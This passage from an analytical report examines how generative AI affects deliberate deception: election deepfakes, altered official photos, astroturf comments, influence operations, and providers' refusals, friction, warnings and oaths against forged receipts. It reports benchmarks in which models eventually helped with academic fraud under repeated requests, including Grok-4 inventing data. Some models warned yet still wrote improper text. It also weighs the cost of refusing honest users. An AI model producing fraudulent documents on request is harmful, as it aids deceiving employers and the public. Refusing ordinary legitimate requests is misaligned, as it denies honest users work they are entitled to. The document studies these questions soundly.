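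Only about one in five of those invited took part, and they may have been more honest than the rest, or more interested in misconduct. An older review by Daniele Fanelli (2009) pooled surveys that mostly asked about misconduct directly, and found that about 2 per cent of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once. Survey results can therefore differ by a factor of two or more because the questions differ, even when behaviour has not changed.

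The Dutch researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct were less likely to admit to committing it, as opportunity theory predicts. This is only a correlation, and people who fabricate may persuade themselves that nobody will notice. Those who felt more pressure to publish were more likely to admit to lesser faults, such as selective reporting. That pressure existed before generative AI, and as writing gets easier it could produce more poor papers even if no more researchers are willing to invent data.

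Researchers do not appear to have repeated the survey question with a comparable group since generative AI came into wide use. Even an exact repeat might miss a moderate change, because the margin of error on the fabrication estimate is 1.4 percentage points. A second survey of the same size would have to find a rate of about 6.3 per cent, almost 50 per cent higher than the first, before chance became an unlikely explanation for the increase.

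## Deliberate deception by governments, companies and campaigns

Most of the evidence on institutional deception comes from cases that someone exposed. Researchers will answer anonymous surveys about their own misconduct, but governments and companies do not answer surveys about how often they lie to the public. Some scholars doubt that easier fabrication matters much to organisations that have always had the means to deceive.

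### The argument that cost was never the limit

In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Easier production would spread more of it only if false stories were scarce or people wanted more than they could find, and neither seems to be true. False stories are plentiful and usually free, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small group, mostly strong partisans and people who distrust institutions, accounts for most of the consumption. A million extra false articles would mainly compete for that group's attention.

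They make a similar argument about quality. Photoshop has let people make convincing fakes for decades, and fact-checkers still have more trouble with crude edits and real pictures taken out of context. AI also helps honest publishers. Because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. Personalised messages still have to reach their targets, which costs more than writing them.

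Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies. Their evidence on personalised persuasion also predates today's much stronger models. But Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence campaigns for OpenAI, supported their point about distribution when he told Michigan Public (2024) that AI gave propagandists more volume and better translations but did not help them find an audience.

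This argument is about how many people false content reaches, not how often organisations produce it. A ministry could publish ten times as many fakes without misleading anyone new if the extra ones went unread, but the increase would still show that it had become more willing to deceive.

### Seventy-eight election deepfakes

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested the sceptical view in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They took all 78 instances of AI use that WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024 and classified each by whether its maker meant to deceive. Half were not deceptive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a voice clone to talk to voters. Of the other 39, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts at political deception.

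For each deceptive case, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, and the estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the 2024 American election, in which "cheap fakes", made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-made content. One cheap fake slowed down Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur her words.

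The review shows that the makers could have produced these fakes cheaply without AI, but not that they would have done so. The best-known fake of that election was a recording that imitated President Biden's voice and told people not to vote. A street magician made it in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. A national party could easily pay $300 for a fake instead of $1, but a volunteer who makes 20 fakes to see which one spreads would have to pay $6,000 instead of $20. AI also removes the need for a voice actor as an accomplice, although the consultant behind the Biden recording still hired the magician, who later described his part.

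Another weakness is that the database lists only cases somebody noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it may have many gaps. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, though it began in September 2023. The seven-to-one ratio is also a proportion for a single year, so it cannot show whether the total number of fakes was rising.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025), which examined how influencers and political consultants use AI, offers a different explanation for the small number of deceptive deepfakes. It found that these creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because a hidden fake could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation. In terms of the earlier inequality, the expected sanction restrains them more than the effort does. If that is right, easier fabrication should matter most to organisations that expect no sanction.

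### Altered images from official accounts

The sceptical argument is weakest for organisations that already have an audience, because they can distribute one more false image with no extra effort. On 22 January 2026 the White House posted on X an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Minnesota civil rights lawyer, that showed her sobbing after her arrest over a protest at a church. The Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted the original about half an hour earlier, and Levy Armstrong looked composed in it.

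Journalists could therefore expose the change by comparing two government posts. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that a Google tool that looks for hidden marks left by the company's own AI first indicated that AI had altered the image, but later indicated that it was authentic. The original image is much better evidence than the tool's results. Levy Armstrong also released her own video of the arrest (Fortune, 2026).

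The White House did not disclose that tears had been added to the picture when it posted it, according to Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026). When The Intercept asked about the change, the White House pointed to a post by Kaelan Dorr, one of its spokesmen, that included the line "The memes will continue." Calling the picture a meme is a weak defence, because it looked like an ordinary news photograph and nothing indicated that it was a joke. Whoever added the tears presumably knew they were false, so the picture deceived anyone who believed it.

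AI probably saved the White House little money, since it could always pay a photo editor, but it may have made more difference to speed. Changing a facial expression convincingly by hand usually takes skilled work, and the altered picture appeared while the arrest was still fresh news.

In October 2026 President Trump posted photographs meant to show a White House column before and after restoration. gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026) reports that a Google tool flagged the "after" picture as made or edited with OpenAI's software, and that the number of steps differed on the two sides of the column. Workers may have restored the column, in which case the picture was false evidence for a true claim.

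Two news organisations have counted AI-made posts on Trump's account on his social media platform, Truth Social. PolitiFact found 36 between his inauguration in January 2025 and that October. The Financial Times found at least 75 among more than 2,700 posts in 2026, or about 3 per cent, according to Mediaite's *Trump Has Averaged a Whopping 19 Truth Social Posts a Day* (2026).

| Period | AI-made posts | Per day |
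|---|---|---|
| Late January to October 2025 | 36 | 0.1 |
| January to March 2026 | About 10 | 0.1 |
| April 2026 | 8 | 0.3 |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 57 | 2.7 |

The daily rate rose about tenfold between April and May. Image generators already took little effort to use in April, so a drop in effort is unlikely to explain such a sudden jump. A change in taste or staff seems more likely. The counts also measure AI use, not deception. For example, PolitiFact counted an image of the Statue of Liberty with a sign around its neck, which nobody would mistake for a photograph.

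### Public comments in other people's names

Public agencies in the United States generally have to accept comments from anyone before they make a rule, so a campaign can reach them without competing for an audience. In June 2025 Southern California's air pollution agency considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 of the comments opposing it came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered campaigning tools, according to records cited in a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by GovTech. Most items on the agency's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, Canary Media reports. The board rejected the plan, though nobody has established that the comments decided the vote.

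Using AI to help willing residents write to an agency deceives nobody, but sending comments in the names of people who never agreed to them is fabrication, which CiviClick denies. When investigators wrote to people on the list, only five replied, and three of them said they had known nothing about the comments sent in their names. Even if those five were typical, the result would be compatible with anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent of the people on the list not knowing about the comments. People angry about the misuse of their names may also have been more likely to reply.

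The agency's checks were still inconclusive in March 2026. That month, 22 state and local officials asked prosecutors to investigate this campaign and a second one aimed at a California air regulator, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supports the rules, sent the officials' letter, so its description of the campaigns is not neutral.

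Mass fabrication is older than generative AI. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about its 2017 internet rules were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had spent $4.2 million on 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each. Contractors carried out the fraud, and the attorney general did not find that the companies knew about it, so the companies may have been careless rather than deceptive.

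At 50 cents each, 20,000 fake comments would have cost about $10,000, a modest sum for an industry fighting a ban on its product. AI may help more by varying the comments than by making them cheaper. Investigators can spot mass-produced comments by their repeated wording, but a language model can phrase each one differently.

### Fake reviews and invented reporters

Companies also faked reviews before they had AI to write them. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the cosmetics firm Sunday Riley of having its staff post reviews of its own products for almost two years. The scheme became public after someone who claimed to have worked there posted an internal email online. A manager who could write the reviews with a chatbot would not need to email staff about them, which would make this kind of leak less likely.

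It is hard to count how many fake reviews companies post using AI. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews with it, but the FTC did not allege that anyone had posted them, and in December 2025 it set aside its order against the company. Counts of reviews that platforms remove do not measure company deception well either, since customers, competitors and paid strangers also write false ones.

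Political organisations can also fabricate journalists. In April 2026 an AI policy group called Encode received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* found no sign of a reporter by that name connected with the site, which had published AI-generated articles attacking critics of the AI industry. It also reported links to Targeted Victory, a political consulting firm, and argued that a political fund associated with OpenAI appeared to be paying for the site. The site was exposed after a badly written email made a lawyer suspicious, so a more careful operation might have gone unnoticed.

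### Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on what AI does for organisations that set out to deceive. OpenAI had banned accounts behind two campaigns, one run from Russia and aimed at Latin America, the other apparently run from Iran. The company can read what such users ask its models to do, so it sees parts of the work that an outside investigator would not.

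| | Russian campaign | Iranian campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Main uses of ChatGPT | Reports to superiors | Polishing articles, pitching them to editors, writing comments |
| False front | A research centre with real local staff | Seven invented journalists |
| Attention | Fact-checks and official denials | Nearly 100 published articles, few reactions on social media |
| OpenAI's impact rating, out of 6 | 5 | 4 |

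The Russian campaign still needed many people. Its research centre recruited staff in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they worked for, and who produced most of its original material in good faith. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that fakes were a minority of the work the Russians gave to AI. The operators also deceived their own superiors by taking credit in their reports for events they had not caused.

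A few fakes nevertheless drew a large response. In one audio clip, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government responded to the clip with a denial. The operators also said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a divisive Ukrainian nationalist. Local media reported one of the events, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to the news.

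Most campaigns that OpenAI tracks rate only 1 or 2. In August 2026 OpenAI described another Russia-linked campaign, built around a fake institute with copied academic papers. The campaign seemed to have reached small audiences. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* noted that the institute listed real experts, including some from the Council, without their consent.

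These results partly support the sceptics. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that both October campaigns did better by placing stories in established outlets than by posting on fake social media accounts, and that OpenAI thought they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". But the Iranian case also shows that making content easier to produce can make it easier to distribute. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the articles language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have found this harder a few years ago. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Better writing brought the campaign an audience its own accounts could not attract, though at least one article appeared in an open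 section where editors do not review posts.

Russia ran similar fronts before generative AI, so its campaign shows an existing deceiver adopting a new tool. The Iranian operation looked to OpenAI like a commercial firm working for hire. If AI lowers the price of such services, organisations that could not previously afford them may start to buy them, and would then be deceiving only because AI had made it affordable. Neither case includes a known customer of this kind.

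OpenAI's ratings also call for some caution, because the company sells the tool, chooses which campaigns to publish and sees only what people do with its own models. If the number of reports doubled in a year, that could be because there were more campaigns or because more investigators were looking for them.

### Why nobody knows the rate

Calculating a rate of deception requires a denominator, such as all the images an agency published or all the safety reports a company issued, and most exposed cases come without one. Exposed cases also leave out the most successful deceptions. Journalists caught the altered arrest photograph quickly because another part of the government had already published the original. If nobody else had photographed or filmed the arrest, the tears might have remained a dispute between witnesses.

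As with fake receipts, the number of exposed fakes can rise just because more people are looking for them. Publicity also distorts the figures, because fakes that involve a president or a celebrity attract more attention than a false inspection record from a small manufacturer. Reports that contain invented references need separate treatment, since most of those errors seem to be careless.

Researchers could roughly estimate the number of undetected cases by comparing independent lists, as ecologists estimate fish populations by marking and recapturing fish. If the WIRED and German Marshall Fund lists shared 40 election deepfakes, the estimated total would be 78 × 133 ÷ 40, or about 259. The method assumes that the lists cover the same period and that every fake is equally easy to find. Famous fakes would tend to appear on both lists, which would make the estimate too low.

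As with expense claims, random sampling would give a better answer. An agency could draw comments at random from similar proceedings before and after 2022, then telephone the people named to ask whether they had agreed to send them. Some would have forgotten, but the older sample would show roughly how common that is. The agency would need about 1,140 answers from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 4 per cent in the share who deny having agreed. Regulators could check companies by comparing randomly chosen published test results with the laboratories' original measurements. To check government photographs, archivists would need the original camera files, including those for pictures that nobody has questioned.

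## Refusals and friction: making fabrication harder at the model

An organisation that profits from false documents has little reason to stop producing them, but it may need someone else's software to make them. A model provider (a company that trains an AI model or runs it for users) can make its model refuse to write a false safety report or draw a false receipt. It can also add friction, such as a warning or a question about purpose, which discourages a use without forbidding it. Both restore some of the effort that generative AI removed. How much deception they prevent depends on how well the provider can tell dishonest requests from honest ones and how easily the people it turns away give up.

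### What a provider can see

In Sampson and Eck's terms, the provider of a model that makes a false receipt is more like a place manager than a guardian, because it owns the software and decides what people may do with it. The provider has no connection with the employer who loses the money, and it seldom learns what the user did with the file.

In 2007 Tamara Madensen, who studied bars, described a place manager's work as organising the space, regulating conduct, controlling access and acquiring resources. A model provider does all four when it designs the interface, trains the model to refuse some requests, decides who can open an account and looks for paying customers. The need for customers can conflict with the rest of the job, as it does when a bar makes money by serving people who have already had enough to drink.

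A provider can change how its model responds to millions of people in a day, which no finance department could do by training clerks. But it can't telephone the restaurant to ask whether the dinner took place. It sees the request to the model but not the expense claim, which goes to an employer who hasn't seen the request.

Sometimes the text of a request gives no sign of deception. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe a fraudulent email that looks identical to a harmless one, and ask how any technical safeguard could tell them apart. Professional rules raise the same difficulty. Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026), in *TenetBench*, read 745 clauses from professional codes of ethics and judged that a piece of writing alone could break only about one in five. Whether a professional breaks the others depends on conduct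 that a provider would not normally see.

A provider or employer can see more when the model does more of the job. An employer that builds a model into its expenses software can compare each receipt with the company's card records, so it is both place manager and guardian. This could often matter, since in Emburse's survey 36 per cent of the people who admitted making fake receipts had used AI tools their employer paid for.

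### The banknote precedent

Makers of software and office equipment have blocked banknote forgery for more than twenty years. According to the Bank for International Settlements' announcement *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting*, the governors of the G10 central banks authorised work in May 2000 on a technical barrier to computer-based counterfeiting. This work produced the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which stops computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing a protected banknote. Central banks gave the code to manufacturers free of charge, and adoption was voluntary. Adobe included it in the version of Photoshop released in October 2003, and many colour copiers used it too, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters*.

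Banknotes were unusually easy to recognise. A country has only a few banknote designs in use, and every genuine copy of a design looks the same. The central bank also controls the design, so it can include features that machines can detect. False alarms do little harm because hardly anyone has an honest need for an exact copy of a banknote. Advertisers and teachers sometimes want a picture of one, and central banks agreed to supply images for lawful reproduction.

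The system works without information about the user's intentions, so it blocks a curious teenager as well as a forger. It does not track what people do with their computers, and BIS said that consumers would notice no difference in how their equipment performed.

No published evidence appears to isolate the Counterfeit Deterrence System's effect on counterfeiting. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* reasonably describes it as one layer of protection among several, but gives no measure of how much it contributes. Digital equipment still produced 54 per cent of the fake notes detected in the United States in 2005, two years after Adobe adopted the system, but people were still using older printers and software, so this does not show that the system failed. Counterfeiting in Canada fell steeply from 2004, but the Bank of Canada introduced better notes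 and trained shop staff at the same time.

Secrecy makes the effect harder to study. The central banks asked Adobe not to publicise the feature, and the Federal Reserve cited confidentiality agreements when it declined to say how many companies had adopted it. Without a list of products that had the feature, outside researchers could not check whether counterfeiters used those products less than other people did. Even that comparison would not have separated counterfeiters who gave up from those who bought a different printer.

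### Receipts, letters and datasets

Receipts vary from shop to shop, and there is no central issuer to add a pattern that software could recognise. People also have many honest reasons to want them. A plumber may need a receipt for a job she has just finished, a software tester may need five hundred to try out an accounting program, and a film crew may need one as a prop.

Letters and datasets are harder still. Statisticians routinely simulate data to test a method, and the simulation is useful because it resembles real measurements. The same file becomes a fabrication if a researcher later reports it as the result of an experiment. The dishonest step therefore often comes after the model has produced the output.

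Identity documents are closer to banknotes, because a passport has a standard design and a single issuer, and few people need a realistic one with invented details. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) accordingly includes identity cards on its priority list and advises providers to block document forgery specifically. It also advises them to scrutinise requests for anything that could serve as proof of identity, official authorisation or evidence, while keeping creative and educational uses practical.

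That advice is sound for passports but less helpful for receipts, because almost any receipt could serve as evidence. A provider could reasonably refuse to draw a realistic passport for anyone and still have no good general rule for receipts.

### Written rules and OpenAI's defence

Providers' written rules are broad. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its services for academic dishonesty and for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", but do not mention receipts or forged documents. An employee who fakes a dinner receipt clearly breaks the rule against fraud, but the rule does not settle whether ChatGPT should draw the receipt, because the image alone does not show whether anyone will use it to claim money.

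The rules also have little legal force. Henderson and Lemley reported in 2024 that no provider had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms, and that in practice providers had only suspended some accounts. They doubt that courts would enforce many of the terms. Since then, penalties have mostly become more graduated. According to ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, Anthropic's revised policy of November 2026 added warnings to its existing penalties, which included suspending or ending a user's access.

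OpenAI has had to explain the gap between its policy and its product since it released a much better image generator in March 2025. Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025) reported that the tool produced plausible fake receipts and job offers. OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson said the company's goal was "to give users as much creative freedom as possible", according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Can Make Fake Receipts So Good, They're Dangerous For Shops*. She suggested that fake receipts could help teach financial literacy or appear in art and product advertisements. OpenAI also told TechRadar (*ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts*) that it monitored images on and off its platform and acted when it found violations.

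This was a deliberate change. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour described moving away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas and towards preventing real-world harm.

The defence is stronger than it may sound, because most people who ask for a picture of a receipt may well be honest. But the examples don't justify everything OpenAI allowed. A lesson on household budgets works just as well with a receipt from an invented shop with "sample" printed across it. Only a few uses, such as film props, justify drawing a clean receipt that could pass for a real shop's.

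OpenAI gave much the same answer a year later. For The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026), a reporter used OpenAI's next image model to make more than 100 fraudulent images, including prescriptions, tax forms, bank alerts and passports. Some had mistakes, such as a receipt with the wrong sales tax. A spokesperson again cited creative freedom, though fake passports are much harder to defend on that ground than fake receipts, and said that the model had several layers of protection. Many forgeries got through those layers, but the article does not report how many requests the model refused, so we can't tell from it how often the protections fail.

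OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a later model, describes layered checks on the request before the model draws anything, on any images the user supplies, and on the finished picture. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. With the better of its two new models, 1.09 per cent of the prompts produced a forbidden image that the checks missed. The card gives separate results for sexual, violent, political and other content, but none for forged documents. The failure rate for that model was highest, at 2.86 per cent, in the category covering violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, but the card does not report how many of those prompts involved documents.

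*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* recommends that providers publish confirmed cases of abuse and what they tested, along with the totals needed to turn the counts into rates. For receipts, the useful figures would be the number of requests, the number refused, and the results for a sample reviewed by hand.

### How often models refuse

Researchers have tested refusals more thoroughly for text than for images. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, which first appeared in Nature in March 2026, reports a test of whether 13 models would help with academic fraud. Alexander Alemi, a researcher at Anthropic working in a personal capacity, and the physicist Paul Ginsparg conceived the test. The requests fell into five classes, from an amateur's question about where to post a theory of gravity to a plan to submit worthless papers under a rival's name.

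GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. When the simulated user kept asking, all 13 models eventually helped with at least some of the requests. Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant to repeated requests for fraud, while versions of xAI's Grok and early versions of GPT were the least resistant. In one case, Grok-4 was asked for a paper with invented results and wrote one that included fake data.

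The finding that every model gave way is less alarming than it sounds, because some requests were innocent and the test counted useful information as help even when the model did not write a fake paper. Anthropic later applied a stricter test, which counted only content that someone could use fraudulently. Its Claude Opus 4.6 produced such content about 1 per cent of the time, compared with more than 30 per cent for Grok-3. Both comparisons favour Claude and involve Anthropic or one of its employees. Claude also did most of the work of designing and running the first test.

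TenetBench gives the ranking some support, since its researchers are in Moscow and a Claude model also came first in their tests, but they did not test Grok or OpenAI's main models. They wrote requests that would break a specific clause of one of fifteen Russian professional codes, and paired each with a legitimate request in the same situation. For instance, a procurement officer might ask a model to justify choosing a supplier that the rules forbid, and then one that the rules allow. The pairs distinguish a careful model from one that refuses everything.

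Fourteen models each received 279 improper requests and their legitimate counterparts. Across all models, 67 per cent of the answers to improper requests contained text that broke the code, most of them without any refusal or warning. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of the improper requests and only 7 of the legitimate ones. No model refused more than 8 legitimate requests.

Many of these breaches involve conflicts of interest or neglected procedures rather than deception. The category closest to deception is misleading communication, with 29 requests. The models followed the code in 37 per cent of their answers to these requests, and the three most careful models did so in 79 per cent. Specialists rated nearly all the requests as plausible for the profession, so the results are probably relevant to ordinary office work, though mostly to work done in Russian.

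Other tests suggest that refusals depend heavily on how openly a user states the purpose. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) gave 16 models requests for help with research misconduct and found that they refused much less often when the misconduct was less obvious. Newer models refused more often than older ones, but the gap remained. The models also did worse on fabrication and plagiarism than on mistreatment of research subjects. *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to raise the income on a pay stub and found that some never tried to, while others tried only with certain wordings. That test used simulated tools and a file marked as a test document, and its authors are affiliated with companies that work on detecting fakes.

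Some of this variation may be intended. A provider may want its model to help when a request looks innocent, since most people who make such requests are innocent.

### What refusals cost honest users

Suppose, as an invented example, that people ask a provider's model for 1,000,000 receipts in a year, and 2 per cent of the requests are fraudulent. If the model refuses 90 per cent of the fraudulent requests and 5 per cent of the legitimate ones, it blocks 18,000 fraudulent requests and 49,000 legitimate ones. Nearly three-quarters of its refusals are mistakes, even though it handles at least 90 per cent of each kind of request correctly.

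The table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time. The second row uses the rates at which Claude Sonnet 5 refused improper and legitimate requests in TenetBench.

| Fraudulent share | Refused if fraudulent | Refused if honest | Fakes stopped | Honest users blocked | Honest users blocked per fake stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 67% | 2.5% | 13,400 | 24,500 | 1.8 |
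| 2% | 90% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 180,000 | 40,000 | 0.2 |
| 2% | 50% | 50% | 10,000 | 490,000 | 49 |

The rate of false refusals matters most when fraud is rare. Reducing it from 5 per cent to 1 per cent spares 39,200 honest users a refusal without letting through any more fakes. Nobody outside the providers knows what share of receipt requests is fraudulent, and the providers may not know either.

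The last row describes a model that can't tell the two kinds of request apart, and requests for receipts may often be close to that case. In TenetBench, the improper request differs in content from its legitimate counterpart, so a careful reader can tell them apart. But a teacher and a dishonest employee may type exactly the same request for a restaurant bill. If they do, a provider that refuses one must refuse both, and it blocks 49 honest people for each fake it stops.

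Whether refusals are worthwhile also depends on how much harm each mistake does. The AI-made receipts that AppZen caught averaged $101. At that value, 18,000 fakes would cost employers about $1.8 million, or $37 for each of the 49,000 honest users in the first row. Refusing would therefore be worthwhile overall if a wrongly blocked user lost less than $37 in time and trouble, which seems likely for someone making a film prop. This assumes that everyone who is refused gives up. If half of the dishonest users turned to another tool, the threshold would fall to about $18.50.

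However, employers would keep the $1.8 million, while the provider would hear from 49,000 annoyed customers. Even a provider with excellent information would therefore refuse less often than employers would like.

### Four kinds of friction

Friction can avoid much of this problem because it does not require the provider to decide who is lying. It affects every user a little instead of turning some away.

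| Step | What it changes for a dishonest user | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| A warning before the document appears | Moral cost and the sense of risk | A few seconds |
| A question about purpose | Moral cost, since the user has to lie outright | A few seconds and some privacy |
| The word "sample" across the document | Effort | Nuisance for anyone who needs a clean copy |
| An identity check | The sense of risk | Privacy, and exclusion for people without papers |

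A question about purpose takes perhaps ten seconds to answer. At $30 an hour, that is about 8 cents of a person's time, or $82,000 for all 980,000 honest users in the example. Eight cents will hardly discourage someone who expects to gain $50, so if the question works, it must be by making the user state a lie. The delegation experiments give some reason to expect this, since people cheated far less through a machine when they had to spell out the false report than when they could set a vague goal. But no experiment seems to have tested the effect of such a question on requests for documents.

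A "sample" overlay spoils the document for fraud but leaves it usable for most teaching, design and software testing. If one honest user in twenty needs a clean receipt, putting the overlay on every receipt would inconvenience 49,000 honest people, the same number as the refusals in the first row. But it would mark all 20,000 fraudulent receipts, while the refusals would stop 18,000. A persistent forger could still get a clean copy some other way, with more work. The overlay doesn't suit the plumber who needs a real receipt for a real job, but a provider might send her to invoicing software that keeps its own records.

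Identity checks are the most burdensome of these steps. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Anthropic may ask Claude users to verify their identity through an outside company, Persona. Someone who has just shown a passport will probably think harder before asking for a false invoice. But checking everyone who wants a receipt would be out of proportion to the harm of a false receipt for a $32 lunch, and it would drive away honest people who don't want to share their identity documents. Checks make more sense for customers who want to produce thousands of documents.

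### Trials of warnings

The best evidence on online warnings comes from research on a much more serious kind of offending. Jeremy Prichard and colleagues wanted to know whether a message could turn people away from illegal sexual material, but for ethical reasons they tested a legal but borderline kind of pornography. In a trial published in 2022, they ran a real men's fitness website that advertised such pornography. Men who clicked on the advertisement were randomly assigned to go straight to the entry page or to see a warning first. Those who saw a warning were less likely to try to enter.

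These men did not know they were in an experiment, which makes the result more convincing than one from a laboratory game. It is still a limited guide to receipts, because the trial recorded whether a man went on to that site, not whether he looked for similar material elsewhere. A message about police may also frighten someone looking for pornography more than someone padding an expense claim.

Fonseca and Grimshaw's tax-return experiment is closer to office fraud. In it, a warning worked better when it responded to a low entry. A provider could copy this by showing a warning only when a request names a real shop, a date and a total, since users who see the same message above every picture will probably stop reading it.

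A warning can trouble the user's conscience, but it doesn't make fabrication any harder if the model has already written the improper text. In TenetBench, the models warned without refusing in 551 answers to improper requests, and 400 of those answers still contained the improper text. Anichkov and colleagues point out that an audit would overrate the models that warn most if it counted warnings as caution. One of the DeepSeek models, for example, warned in 100 of its 279 answers and produced the improper text in 79 of them.

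A refusal can also point the user towards an honest alternative, as Meguimtsop and colleagues found most refusals did. This could be particularly useful for receipts if, as AppZen's chief executive believes, many employees begin by recreating a receipt they have lost. An employee directed to ask the restaurant for a copy, or to fill in the employer's form for missing receipts, could be reimbursed without learning how easy forgery is.

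### Oaths and signatures

A provider could also ask users to promise not to present a document as real. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested similar promises in a study published in 2024. They had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a tax game for money, and compared 21 honesty oaths with no oath. Ten of the oaths increased honest payment by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The others had no clear effect.

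The researchers chose the oaths with the help of 44 experts, who failed to predict which would work best. A provider should therefore test its wording on real users instead of trusting its own judgment. The effect may also be smaller in practice, since people in a game read an oath once, while someone who makes receipts every week would soon tick the box without thinking.

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration at the top, before answering, than at the bottom. Government agencies adopted the practice. In 2020 the same researchers and others published six more experiments, with nearly 5,800 participants in total, that found no effect.

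A year later, outside researchers showed that somebody had fabricated the data in the original paper's experiment on car insurance customers. The distances customers had supposedly driven were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with none above that, whereas real distances cluster around a typical value. The journal retracted the paper. The fabrication predates generative AI, and readers took nine years to notice it.

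The retraction shows how little evidence there was for moving the signature, an easy fix that many institutions had already made to their forms. It does not count against oaths in general, because Shu and colleagues compared two positions for the same signature, while Zickfeld and colleagues compared an oath with no oath.

Reminders can also go to the model instead of the user. In the delegation experiments, general reminders to the model were less effective than a ban on the specific lie, as Scientific American also reports.

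### Who gives up

Friction at the model should reduce the number of small fakes much more than it reduces the total amount stolen, as the worked example about receipts illustrates. When a fake takes $1 of effort, 5.8 per cent of staff would cheat on a $50 claim. If friction adds $4 of effort, the share falls to 5.0 per cent, a reduction of about 14 per cent. The same friction reduces the share by 44 per cent on a $30 claim (from 1.8 to 1.0 per cent), but by only 2 per cent on a $200 claim (from 35.8 to 35.0 per cent). In each case, the people who give up are the 0.8 per cent of staff for whom cheating was barely worthwhile.

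Committed offenders have more ways to get around a chatbot's refusal. A person who has made false receipts for years already knows about template websites and can go back to them. Someone who has never made one, and who asked a chatbot only because it was already open, is more likely to drop the idea. The Canadian counterfeiters roughly fit this pattern, as casual forgers gave up before the gangs did.

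Refusals may also change how users who are undecided about fabricating something see the act. An employee who has told himself that everyone tidies up their expenses may find this harder to believe after receiving a refusal that labels his request as fraud. Refusals would then weaken excuses as well as add effort, and the effect on excuses could last longer. The tests of models provide no direct evidence of this, because they measured what the models did and had no real users.

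For an organisation that wants a false safety report, $4 of effort is negligible. A refusal could still matter because it may force a dishonest manager to find human accomplices again. GPT-4 followed instructions to cheat that people often declined, which suggests that a provider could make a large difference by training its models to refuse.

Current models may be least reliable at making required disclosures, which is where organisations most need them to be reliable. A company can mislead the public by leaving a failed test out of an otherwise accurate report. In TenetBench, the eleven less careful models followed 29 per cent of the clauses that forbid something, but only 14 per cent of those that require something, such as a disclosure. Models usually break the second kind by leaving something out. The three most careful models followed a little over 70 per cent of each kind, so the weakness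 is avoidable. But a provider's checks can only compare a report with what the user has told the model, and a manager who wants to hide a failed test need not mention it.

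## Logging and provenance marks: making fabrication easier to trace

A provider that agrees to generate a receipt can still log the request or mark the file to identify the tool that made it. These measures can raise the chance of detection, p in the earlier inequality, but they don't make the receipt harder to produce. They deter an employee only if he or she knows about them and believes that someone can and will check.

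### Restaurant tills and charity calls

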